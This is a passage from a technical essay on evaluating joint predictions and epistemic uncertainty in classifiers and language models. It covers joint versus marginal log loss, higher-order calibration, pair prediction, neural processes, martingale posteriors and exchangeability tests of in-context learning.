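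In classification, the exchange of marginals behind XLL can fail because the labels are not numbers. Ensemble A from the first section gave label 1 a probability of 0.5 on each of two inputs, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two labels. Suppose a reference model gives label 1 a probability of 0.5 on the first input and 0.9 on the second. Combining these probabilities with Ensemble A's correlation would require a probability of 0.546 that both labels are 1. That is more than the 0.5 probability that the first label is 1, so no such joint prediction exists. With more than two possible labels, a single correlation could not describe the dependence between the labels of two inputs.

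A simple compromise is to report the joint loss and the marginal loss side by side. *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?* splits the log score into the sum of a marginal score and a copula score to work out which part explains the difference between two forecasts. The same split works for classifiers without a reference model. Subtracting the sum of the marginal losses from the joint log loss shows how much a model gains or loses by departing from the product of its own marginals. Unlike XLL, this method does not put all models on the same marginals, so a model with poor marginals may gain more from its correlations simply because they make up for other errors.

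### Later uses

Kirsch, Kossen and Gal proposed new tests based on active learning, building on work by Wen and colleagues and by Osband and colleagues. They also connected transductive active learning, one of Wang and colleagues' measures, to expected predictive information gain. This rule picks the label expected to most reduce the model's uncertainty about the labels of the inputs it will have to predict.

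Research on language models has also used joint log loss on specially chosen batches. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) evaluates models that predict which answers people will prefer. It notes that random queries in high dimensions are typically almost independent, but it keeps the joint log loss and uses dyadic sampling to choose the batches.

Work on models with several numerical outputs has also changed the correlations while leaving other predictions alone. *Residual Correlation as a Diagnostic for Joint-Uncertainty Gains from GP Coregionalisation* (2026) starts with a deep ensemble that treats the outputs as independent. Adding a covariance matrix estimated from the ensemble's errors on held-out data, without changing its point predictions, improved the joint log loss on 13 of 16 datasets, by an average of 0.80 across all 16. These correlations are between outputs rather than inputs,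 but the scoring problem is the same. When the network learned the full covariance together with its means, the average improvement was only 0.34, and the strength of the correlations in the original errors no longer predicted which datasets would benefit. Changes in the accuracy of the means had also affected the joint loss.

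## The case that per-input tests are often enough

For many uses of a classifier, dependence between the labels of different inputs makes no difference. A spam filter handles each message separately, and the harm from one mistake does not depend on whether the filter made others. On this view, researchers should test a model's uncertainty one input at a time unless they have a specific reason to do more.

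### When marginals determine the best action

Suppose the reward for an action $a$ is a sum of terms that each depend on one label:

$$r(a,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{\tau} r_t(a, y_t).$$

Let $P$ be any joint prediction, and let $P_t$ be its marginal prediction for label $t$. The expected reward is then

$$\sum_y P(y)\sum_t r_t(a,y_t) = \sum_t \sum_{y_t} P_t(y_t)\, r_t(a,y_t).$$

The right-hand side comes from swapping the two sums and then, for each $t$, summing $P(y)$ over all the labels except $y_t$, which leaves $P_t(y_t)$. This is the linearity of expectation, which holds whether or not the labels are independent. Two joint predictions with the same marginals therefore give every action the same expected reward, so the same action is best under both.

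The proof still works when the choices for different inputs affect each other. In selective prediction, a model abstains on the inputs where it is most uncertain, and researchers average its loss on the rest over all abstention rates. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, point out that an input's uncertainty score matters here only relative to the scores of the other inputs. But once the order of abstention is fixed, this average is a weighted sum of losses on single inputs, so marginals are enough to find the best order.

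The converse holds too. Suppose that the marginals always determine an action's expected reward. Take two labels that are each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5. They might always match or always differ, and the expected reward has to be the same either way:

$$r(0,0) + r(1,1) = r(0,1) + r(1,0).$$

Changing the first label must therefore change the reward by the same amount whatever the second label is, so the reward is a sum of one term per label. The same argument works for any two labels in a longer list, with the others held fixed.

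Additive rewards also make good decisions much easier to guarantee. If the reward is an average of terms between 0 and 1, the argument behind Wen and colleagues' theorem applies to each term, and the result falls short of the best by at most $\sqrt{2\bar\epsilon}$, where $\bar\epsilon$ is the average marginal KL loss against the posterior predictive. An average loss of 0.005 nats per input therefore guarantees a result within 0.1 of the best, however many inputs there are. With an arbitrary reward, the same guarantee requires a joint loss of 0.005 nats over all the inputs.

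### Deferring a case to a person

Suppose a hospital uses a model to read X-rays. A wrong reading costs 100, and sending the scan to a radiologist, who is always right, costs 10. If the model's reading is wrong with probability $q$, relying on it has an expected cost of $100q$, so the hospital should send the scan to the radiologist when $q$ is above 0.1. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) traces rules of this kind to a 1970 result by Chow.

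It makes no difference here whether the scan is ambiguous or merely unfamiliar to the model. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) likewise notes that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now. The source would matter if the radiologist also misread ambiguous scans, because deferral would then help only with the errors the radiologist avoids. Even then, the hospital could decide about each scan separately.

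Automating 100 scans, each with a 5% chance of a wrong reading, has an expected cost of 500, compared with 1,000 for the radiologist, regardless of how the errors are related. But suppose that more than ten errors in the batch would also trigger an investigation costing 20,000, and that the hospital must either automate the whole batch or defer all of it. The errors might be independent, or they might share a cause. In the second case, there is a 10% chance of a scanner fault that raises the error rate from 2% to 32%.

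| | Independent errors | Possible shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given reading is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Chance of more than ten errors | 0.011 | 0.10 |
| Expected cost of automating | 730 | 2,500 |
| Cost of deferring every scan | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The marginals are identical, yet the hospital should automate in one case and defer in the other.

Dependence can matter even when costs add up, if some labels arrive before later choices. In the example without the investigation, the radiologist could read ten scans first, then read the other 90 only if the model misread at least two of the ten. With a possible shared fault, the expected cost of this plan is about 386, below the 500 for full automation, because errors in the first ten scans are evidence of a fault. With independent errors, it is about 589. The proof for additive costs doesn't apply to this plan, because the choice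 for the later scans depends on the labels of the earlier ones.

### What the usual benchmarks test

The standard tests cover different aspects of a marginal prediction:

| Test | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the most probable label is right | Whether the probabilities are sensible |
| Log loss | How much probability the model gave to the labels that occurred | Why the model is uncertain |
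| Calibration error | The gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies | Whether the model can tell inputs apart |
| Out-of-distribution detection | Whether unfamiliar inputs get higher uncertainty scores than familiar ones | Whether the scores match the model's errors |

If 30% of scans show a fracture, a model that predicts 0.3 for every scan has no calibration error. A model that predicts 0.9 for a quarter of the scans and 0.1 for the rest also has no calibration error if fractures occur at those rates in the two groups. The first model has an accuracy of 70% and a log loss of 0.61 nats, while the second has an accuracy of 90% and a log loss of 0.33 nats. Calibration on familiar data may also not carry over to unfamiliar data. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) reports that adjusting uncertainty estimates to fit familiar data can make them worse on unfamiliar data.

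For out-of-distribution detection, researchers usually report the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, uses ImageNet photographs as the familiar inputs. The unfamiliar ones come from two collections that resemble ImageNet and two that differ more from it.

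These benchmarks remain standard partly because they are easy to run. They need only one label per input and work on any classifier, including one with no epistemic index. Researchers don't have to decide which inputs to group together, and a test set of 10,000 photographs gives 10,000 terms to average, rather than the 1,000 it would give in batches of ten. Researchers are still developing per-input scores. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (Manchingal, 2025) proposes one for models that predict a set of plausible distributions, combining the distance from the set to the true label with a penalty for imprecise predictions.

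However, per-input tests do not all measure the same thing. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on CIFAR-10H, which has about fifty human labels for each of 10,000 photographs. Having so many labels let them estimate each prediction's regret, its expected loss beyond that of the best possible prediction. They ranked the methods by how well their uncertainty scores identified regret. This ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by selective prediction, but only 0.18 with the ranking by active learning, and 0.18 or 0.04 with the ranking by out-of-distribution detection, depending on how unfamiliar the inputs were. On other datasets, using true regret to choose which images to label generally worked worse than using ordinary uncertainty scores.

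The same paper gives a theoretical explanation. The ideal score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the ratio of two input densities, which does not involve the labels. For active learning, it is how much a new label would improve the retrained model across all inputs. A method that does well at either task may therefore be poor at identifying its own avoidable errors.

Hofman and colleagues conclude that researchers should match the uncertainty measure to the task. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* derives the measure from the decision by defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the action that looks best under the model. Squared error then gives variance, and log loss gives entropy. Matching the measure to the task supports per-input tests when losses add up across inputs. By the same reasoning, a hospital that will be investigated if a batch contains too many errors needs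 a measure that covers the whole batch.

Other papers, like that of Linander and colleagues, use "joint" for something other than labels across inputs. *JUCAL* jointly calibrates two constants, one for the sharpness of each ensemble member's predictions and one for the disagreement between members. It chooses the pair that minimizes the ordinary log loss on single inputs, and has reduced that loss by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. It scales disagreement by the same factor everywhere, so the correlation between the members' scores at two inputs does not change. Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, call for a joint distribution $p(x,y \mid \mathcal D)$ of one input and its label given the training data, so that a model can also recognize inputs from outside its domain.

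### What one label per input cannot show

In the *probly* benchmark, evidential networks were among the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs. An evidential network outputs a distribution $Q$ over label probabilities at an input, and its training loss compares $Q$ with a single observed label. But the probability of one label under $Q$ is the average $E_Q[p(y)]$, so we cannot tell from a single label how spread out $Q$ is, just as one flip cannot distinguish the two coins.

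No choice of loss can fix this. Suppose a learner believes $Q$ but reports $R$, and let $L(R,y)$ be the loss when label $y$ occurs. The learner's expected loss is

$$\sum_y E_Q[p(y)]\, L(R,y).$$

It depends on $Q$ only through the average prediction. If two beliefs have the same average, the same reports are best for both, so honesty cannot be the only best strategy for each. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, reach a similar conclusion for two broad classes of losses. (Their theorem for classification also rules out losses under which honesty ties for best, which goes too far. With two labels, the squared error of the average probability is such a loss and meets their first condition.)

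*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022), an earlier paper by the same researchers, first shows the problem for a loss that averages the ordinary log loss over $Q$. Because log loss is convex, concentrating $Q$ on its average never increases the loss. After seven heads in ten flips, the best report is complete certainty that the probability of heads is 0.7, just as it would be after 700 heads in 1,000.

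Many evidential methods prevent this by penalizing reports that differ from a uniform distribution. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, largely determines the reported uncertainty. In simulations with ten flips of a fair coin, where the maximum entropy was 9.97 bits, the best report had an entropy of 0 bits for $\lambda = 0.00001$, 7.4 for $\lambda = 0.1$ and 9.96 for $\lambda = 10$. With $\lambda = 10$, the entropy was still 4.9 bits after 100,000 flips.

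Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, respond by replacing probability for this purpose with a rating from 0 to 1 of how plausible each prediction is. The ratings need not add up to 1, so complete ignorance means rating every prediction 1. This gives the training loss a clearer justification, but the method rates predictions for one input at a time and does not supply a probability for a combination of labels across several inputs.

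The objection also applies to ensembles. If every test input has one label and is unrelated to the others, no amount of test data can show that the members disagree by the right amount. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) proves that if a predictor meets a stricter form of calibration, its spread (for an ensemble, the members' disagreement) doesn't help to predict a single label once its average prediction is known. Someone who tests only marginals can therefore argue that they test everything such data can check.

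### Repeated and related inputs

Researchers can run different checks when they have more than one label for the same input. Bengs and colleagues note in their 2022 paper that repeated flips of the same coin all provide evidence about one unknown probability. In ordinary machine learning, researchers get similar evidence by assuming that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give an example with X-rays. For every scan in a large group, a model predicts a 50% chance that the patient needs a cast. Either all the scans are truly ambiguous, or half clearly show that a cast is needed and half clearly show that it isn't. With one doctor's label per scan, the two cases look the same. With two independent labels per scan, the doctors disagree on about half the scans in the first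 case and on none in the second.

They develop higher-order calibration from this idea. The researcher groups all inputs for which the model predicts the same mixture of label probabilities. The model passes if the true probabilities within each group follow that mixture. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average in each group, with no assumptions about how the data arise. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies a simpler version for two labels, in which the model predicts only the mean and variance of the unknown probability.

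The number of labels per input limits how much of the mixture researchers can check. If each label is 0 or 1, and $p$ is the probability of a 1, then $k$ labels per input reveal only the averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^k$. For example, $p$ might be uniform between 0 and 1, or it might be 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability. Both mixtures give the same probability to every combination of up to three labels, but the probability that four labels are all 1 is 0.200 under the first and 0.194 under the second. Two labels per input are enough to check some common uncertainty measures, such as those based on squared error. Researchers can also train on paired labels, as in *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024). But some labels cannot be repeated, such as a patient's health outcome, which occurs only once.

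Higher-order calibration still concerns one input at a time. Ensembles A and B from the first section predict the same mixture at each input, so both could pass the test despite their opposite joint predictions. To tell them apart, researchers need labels for different inputs that share a source of uncertainty, such as scans from the same scanner.

Joint tests also need many groups of related inputs. Ten thousand scans from one scanner can show whether that scanner is faulty, but checking a predicted 10% chance of a fault takes scans from many scanners. The labels in each group must also depend on the same unknown. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a case with two inputs, where all the training data come from the first and its labels are fair coin flips. An unknown bit determines the label of the second input. One label from the second input is enough to identify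 that bit, while even unlimited data from the first provide no information about it.

### Wrong priors and wrong models

When data cannot determine how labels depend on each other, the joint prediction comes from the prior. Suppose two people each think a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads on the next flip. One considers every probability of heads equally likely, and so gives two heads in a row a probability of 0.33. The other uses a beta prior with both parameters equal to 0.1, which is concentrated near 0 and 1, and gives two heads a probability of 0.46. After both see five heads in ten flips, their predictions for two more heads are almost the same, at 0.269 and 0.272. Repeated flips correct the prior because both people correctly assume that all the flips share one probability.

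A mistake about how different inputs are related can be much worse. Suppose the true function is $f(x) = w|x|$, where $w$ is an unknown number with a standard normal distribution, and a model uses $f(x) = wx$ with the same distribution for $w$. Before training, the model's marginal prediction matches the true distribution at every input. But the true values at 1 and −1 are always equal, while the model always gives them opposite signs. After training on a high value at 1, it will predict a low value at −1.

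With measurement noise of variance 1, the correct joint prediction for the labels at 1 and −1 has an expected log loss 0.14 nats lower than the product of marginals. The model's joint prediction has a loss 0.52 nats higher than that product. Someone who is unsure of a correlation's sign may therefore do better to ignore the correlation.

Bayesian theory offers limited protection against such mistakes. Its usual guarantee is that the posterior settles on the truth as data accumulate, but Ahdritz and colleagues stress that this holds only if the true function is one the model allows, which is often impossible to check. In this example, data from positive inputs alone would fit the model perfectly and make it more confident about negative inputs as well. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* argues more generally that a model's own uncertainty doesn't reliably show whether people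 can trust it, and recommends evaluation against outside evidence.

That is a reason to distrust an untested joint prediction, but per-input tests cannot replace a joint test. Before training, the correct model and the wrong one would get the same score on any per-input test. A joint test could distinguish them, but only if the batch included both positive and negative inputs.

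## The case for training on pairs and sequences of labels

Most of the methods so far get the dependence between labels from the designer's choices, such as a prior or a set of random starting weights. A wrong choice can make the joint prediction worse than a product of marginals. Another option is to train a network on labels that occurred together, so that it learns the dependence from data. The network then needs no distribution over its weights, because it can make a joint prediction by the chain rule of probability:

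$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \hat P\big(y_t \mid x_t, (x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_{t-1},y_{t-1})\big).$$

A program takes the network's probability for the first label, adds that label to the network's input, takes the probability for the second label, and continues to the end of the batch. It then multiplies the probabilities. For ten heads from the coin that always lands the same way, a well-trained network would give 0.5 for the first flip and 1 for each of the others, so the product is 0.5.

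This network takes the labels as inputs and keeps its weights fixed, whereas an incremental learner would have to train a copy of itself on each label. Its training loss also matches the goal of joint prediction more closely than an epinet's single-label loss does, because the log losses along a sequence add up to the joint log loss.

### Two answers to one question

The shortest sequence has two labels for the same input. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues train a network on questions that two people answered independently. The network predicts one person's answer from the question alone, and the other's from the question and the first answer. The paper compares seeing the first answer to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know it. If people disagree about a question, knowing the answer means knowing how often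 people give each answer.

Suppose a network cannot tell two kinds of yes-or-no question apart. People answer "yes" 90% of the time to one kind and 30% of the time to the other, and the two kinds are equally common. The network's best single prediction is 0.6, as it would be if people answered "yes" 60% of the time to every question. The pairs of answers differ:

| Two answers | Every question at 60% | Half at 90%, half at 30% |
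|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Yes, no | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| No, yes | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| No, no | 0.16 | 0.25 |

If every question is at 60%, a first "yes" leaves the prediction for the second answer at 0.36/0.6, or 0.6. With the two kinds of question, it raises the prediction to 0.45/0.6, or 0.75, because it is evidence that the question is of the 90% kind. The size of the change shows how far off the original prediction was:

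$$V(y \mid x) = \hat P(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat P(y \mid y, x) - \hat P(y \mid x)\big].$$

Here $\hat P(y \mid y, x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ when the first answer was also $y$. In the example, $V$ is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09. Its square root is 0.3, which is how far off the prediction of 0.6 is for every question.

The derivation uses the same identity as the coin example. A calibrated network's prediction for a pair is the average of $p(y_1)\,p(y_2)$ over the questions it treats alike, where $p$ is the true probability of an answer. The probability it gives to the same answer twice is therefore $E[p^2]$. Subtracting $(E[p])^2$ leaves the variance of $p$, which is $V$. Johnson and colleagues prove that a network is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single predictions and its covariances are calibrated with respect to the true probabilities. Calibration on pairs is the two-label case of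 the higher-order calibration in the previous section.

### What a calibrated network guarantees

For a calibrated network, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities equals the average of $V$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the error exceeds $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ with probability at most $\beta$. For this bound to guarantee an error of at most 0.1 in 95% of cases, $V$ must be no more than 0.0005. If the network originally gives an answer a probability of 0.5, seeing that answer once may then raise the probability to no more than 0.501, so the network's calibration has to be accurate to about the third decimal place.

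Another guarantee concerns answers that no expert would ever give. Define the network's confidence in an answer as

$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat P(y \mid x)}{\hat P(y \mid y, x)} = \frac{(E[p])^2}{E[p^2]}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio is at most the share of the questions treated alike for which $p$ is above zero. The probability that an answer from the network is impossible is therefore at most $1 - C$. If experts give a particular answer 40% of the time to half the questions and never to the rest, $C$ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and the limit of 50% is exact. In the earlier example $C$ is 0.8, so the limit is 20%, although none of the answers are impossible.

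Both guarantees assume calibration, but pairs of labels can also expose poor calibration. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and let $\hat p$ be any prediction for a question whose true probability is $p$. Then

$$E\big[(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)\big] = (p - \hat p)^2.$$

Using one label twice would add $p(1-p)$, the label's own variance. Johnson and colleagues use this fact and a held-out set of pairs to rescale $V$ and get confidence intervals that require no assumptions about how the labels arise. The intervals are correct for a stated share of random inputs, but not necessarily for any particular input.

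### Experiments with pairs

They tested pair prediction on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about fifty human labels each. Every method trained on the same labels, and the researchers compared each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual figure. They also made a harder version by adding classes and scrambling the middle of each image. The errors below are sums over the labels, and SNGP is a network whose last layer approximates a Gaussian process:

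| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Estimated, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction with SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pair prediction, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| SNGP alone | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.087 | 0.163 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of that error did not change. Pair prediction compares the network's answers with people's, so unlike disagreement among members, it includes errors that every member makes. The best pair predictor was also as accurate as the ensemble on the original photographs, at 94.9%.

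Another experiment used text. A transformer with 19 million parameters learned to make true statements about digits of π, with early digits appearing more often in training. For digit 2,506, which it had not learned, it gave the statement "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 2.4% when the first answer was the same statement. The confidence $C$ was therefore only 0.09. By discarding low-confidence statements, the researchers could keep more answers with a lower rate of falsehoods than by filtering on probability or on agreement among samples. Because the model was imperfectly calibrated, $C$ occasionally reached 10,000 or more after a malformed first answer, although it should never exceed 1. The researchers therefore filtered by the distance of $C$ from 1.

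In a navigation test, experts crossed a frozen lake while avoiding an unsafe patch whose position they knew, and a network learned from pairs of their routes. The position was hidden from the network half the time, and in those cases the confidence filter rejected routes across the lake and kept the ones around it. One expert route from a new episode would have helped the network locate the patch in that episode, but more training demonstrations would not have. A high $V$ therefore does not mean that more training data of the same kind would improve the prediction.

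### From pairs to sequences

To learn how labels depend on each other across inputs, a network has to train on sequences with different inputs, because pairs of answers to one question don't contain this information. *Conditional Neural Processes* (2018) describes an early design that learns from many functions. For each function, the network receives some inputs with their outputs and predicts the outputs at other inputs, called targets. It converts each observed input-output pair into a list of numbers, averages the lists, and uses the average to predict each target.

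The original design's joint prediction is a product of marginals, so it treats the labels of two targets as independent. But adding the first target's label to the observed data changes the prediction for the second, which contradicts that independence. Young (2026), in *On the Conditioning Consistency Gap in Conditional Neural Processes*, measures the change as a Kullback–Leibler divergence and proves that, under mild conditions, it shrinks with the square of the number $n$ of observations. If all the constants in the simplest bound are set to 1, the divergence is at most 0.08 nats after four observations and 0.0002 nats after a hundred.

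Young's conclusion that the inconsistency is negligible for moderately large $n$ holds for two labels but can fail for many. A perfect predictor's updates also shrink at this rate, so a small change may mean only that one more label has little effect. Suppose we have measured an unknown average about a hundred times, so its remaining variance is 1% of the measurement noise variance. By a formula from Mittal and colleagues, the product of marginals then loses 0.00005 nats on the next two labels, but 0.15 nats on the next 100 and 3.8 nats on the next 1,000.

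The chain rule removes the contradiction by feeding each target's label back in as an observation. This can be slow because the network must reprocess the growing set of observations for every label. *Efficient Autoregressive Inference for Transformer Probabilistic Models* (2025) avoids most of the repetition by processing the original observations once and storing later labels in a separate buffer. This made joint sampling up to 20 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

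Prior-fitted networks take the same approach with artificial data. A researcher writes a program that draws random labelling processes and generates a table of data from each. The network learns to predict hidden labels from the rest of the table. The posterior predictive under the program's distribution over labelling processes minimizes the average log loss, so the choice of artificial data determines the prior. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) links the uncertainty of TabPFN, a prominent network of this type, to its designers' prior. A trained network can predict the missing labels in a new table without any change to its weights.

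### Uncertainty as missing data

A prior-fitted network gives a distribution for the next label but, as Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, point out, no uncertainty about an average or a quantile. Their remedy treats that uncertainty as a lack of future data. If someone had unlimited data, they could simply compute the average. *Martingale posterior distributions* (2021) turns this idea into a procedure:

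1. Draw the next label from the model's prediction.
2. Add it to the data and draw another, until the sequence is very long.
3. Compute the quantity of interest from the whole sequence.
4. Repeat many times from the original data.

The martingale posterior is the distribution of results across sequences simulated from a model's predictions. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four flips, and the model predicts heads with probability $(1+h)/(2+n)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips. Its next prediction is 2/3. Over many long simulated sequences, the final share of heads averages 2/3 with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the model always predicted 2/3, regardless of earlier flips, the share would approach 2/3 in every sequence, showing no uncertainty about the coin.

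The name comes from the condition that the predictions form a martingale, which means that the expected next prediction equals the current one. In the example, heads would raise the prediction from 2/3 to 5/7 and tails would lower it to 4/7. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3. Imagined labels contain no new information, so on average they should leave the prediction unchanged. According to *Martingale Posterior Cox Processes* (2026), an equivalent form of this condition is sufficient for the posterior to exist. If the sequence is also exchangeable, the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior, by an argument that *Bayesian Predictive Inference Beyond Martingales* (2025) traces to Doob in 1949.

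*Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) applies this view to transformers. In its example, a model is given some of a patient's answers to a questionnaire and simulates the rest. The simulations represent the model's uncertainty about the patient's mental state, so no one has to define a variable for that state. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) uses the same definition of uncertainty to choose which questions a language model should ask.

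Generating long sequences can improve decisions. Mittal and colleagues trained a transformer for each arm of a two-armed bandit with noisy rewards and ran Thompson sampling for 100 steps. Drawing whole sequences of rewards reduced regret by up to 60% compared with drawing only the next reward. An agent that draws only the next reward keeps choosing the worse arm by mistake, because a single reward includes noise that doesn't shrink as the model learns about the arm. In active learning, using sequences achieved the same accuracy with nearly ten times fewer labels. Both experiments used artificial data from the same kind of process the transformers had trained on. *TabMGP* (2025) adds evidence from real datasets, where martingale posteriors built only from TabPFN's predictions also gave reliable uncertainty, though the paper notes gaps in the theory of when this should work.

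### When the order matters

A mixture of functions gives the same joint prediction whatever the order of the inputs. A network that uses the chain rule does so only if, for any two inputs and labels,

$$\hat P(y_1 \mid x_1)\,\hat P(y_2 \mid x_2, x_1, y_1) = \hat P(y_2 \mid x_2)\,\hat P(y_1 \mid x_1, x_2, y_2).$$

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two labels when it predicts them separately. Given the first label, it assigns 0.9 to the second, but given the second, it assigns only 0.6 to the first. The joint probability is 0.45 in one order and 0.30 in the other, so the joint log loss is 0.80 or 1.20 nats. A decision based on these predictions might depend on which input came first in the file.

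Designers have tried to prevent this by making each prediction ignore the order of the earlier examples. To do this, Ye and Namkoong changed which examples the transformer could draw on at each step. Their model produced better posteriors than one trained on shuffled data, with 41 times fewer parameters. But Mittal and colleagues, including Namkoong, later showed that such designs do not guarantee exchangeability.

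In their counterexample, each label is 0 or 1, and the model gives label 0 a probability of 1/3 on each of the first two steps. On the third step, that probability is the average of the first two labels. Swapping the first two labels never changes the third prediction, yet the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability 4/9, while 1, 0, 1 and 0, 1, 1 each have 1/9. The model also violates the martingale condition, since the probability of a 0 is 1/3 on the second step and averages 2/3 on the third.

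In the experiments on artificial data, an ordinary transformer matched the order-blind design on sequences of the length used in training and did about 10% better on longer ones. It also took less computation to run, because it could reuse earlier calculations.

Another remedy is to average the joint probability over different orders, as *Amortized Probabilistic Conditioning for Optimization, Simulation and Inference* (2024) recommends. Ten labels have 3,628,800 possible orders, so in practice a program averages over a random sample of them. In the example with two inputs, the average probability is 0.375, which gives a loss of 0.98 nats. The losses for the two orders average 1.00 nats, so averaging the probabilities lowers the loss by 0.02 nats. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, use this reduction to measure how much order dependence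 adds to the loss. They argue that a violation of exchangeability should count as a measurable loss, not as proof that a model isn't Bayesian.

*Convolutional Conditional Neural Processes* (2024) notes that chain-rule predictions can depend on the number of targets as well as their order. Averaging over orders does not remove the dependence on the number of targets. In the counterexample with three labels, averaging over all orders gives each label a probability of 4/9 of being 0, but the probability is 1/3 if the model predicts only two of them.

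### Tests on language models

Language models generate text by the chain rule, so researchers can run these checks on them directly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, motivate their checks with a clinical trial. A drug company has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to generate the other 50 to help decide whether to stop the trial early. The generated patients should not change the predicted success rate on average, and the order in which the model generates them should not matter.

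They gave models simulated data with known probabilities and made them continue the sequence many times. They checked whether the average outcome stayed constant along the sequence. They also checked whether the covariance between a generated outcome and a later one was the same at any distance between them, as it must be if both depend on one fixed unknown. The models included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and several versions of GPT up to GPT-4.

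With 50 observed coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, though GPT-4 failed in several cases. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. With normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on a medical task posed in words. Falck and colleagues conclude that these models are not Bayesian when they learn from examples in a prompt. Small errors accumulate over long sequences, which weakens the evidence from those failures. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 22% chance of at least one error in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100.

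Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, ran a similar test on multiple-choice questions. They told a model to answer the same question again and again, with its earlier answers in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average prediction drifted over roughly the first five answers and then became stable. The drift was smaller if the prompt began with a few "seed" answers that the model had given when asked the question normally. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones reduced the drift further. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions:

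| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking once | 78% | 3.04 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50% | 1.52 | 0.127 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78% | 0.88 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 77% | 0.79 | 0.067 |

Without seeds, the model's predictions stabilized but became much less accurate than its first ones. With five seeds, its accuracy recovered and its log loss was far lower than with a single answer, but its calibration error was higher. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian inference but not sufficient for good uncertainty estimates.

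The martingale property also leaves open what the repeated answers mean. If a model treats an earlier answer as coming from an expert, it should repeat that answer. If it treats the answer as its own guess, its prediction should not change, because the guess adds no evidence. Both patterns satisfy the martingale condition, but the first implies complete uncertainty about a fixed answer and the second implies none, as with the two coins. In pair prediction, a person provides the first answer during training, so the network can learn how much evidence such answers provide.

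Newer models do much better when they can work through the calculation. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested language models in an invented world of protein classes, where random probability distributions link each class to the results of experiments. The researchers fixed the prior in advance, so they could compare a model's stated beliefs with the correct posterior after each experiment. Models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the posterior exactly and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

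Falck and colleagues' conclusion therefore does not extend to reasoning models on problems with explicit probabilities. But Filbry and colleagues tested the beliefs a model states after a calculation. Sampling future answers relies on the probabilities the model gives to its next answer, which may differ from its stated beliefs. A reasoning model can instead make a joint prediction by applying the mixture formula to its stated posterior, with hypotheses such as the protein classes in place of functions.

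## Which inputs to test together

A joint score can detect dependence only between inputs in the same batch. If the labels in a batch are unrelated, a model that ignores dependence scores no worse for it. In *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*, Osband and colleagues examine how to choose the batch, starting with the example of a bag of coins.

### The bag of coins

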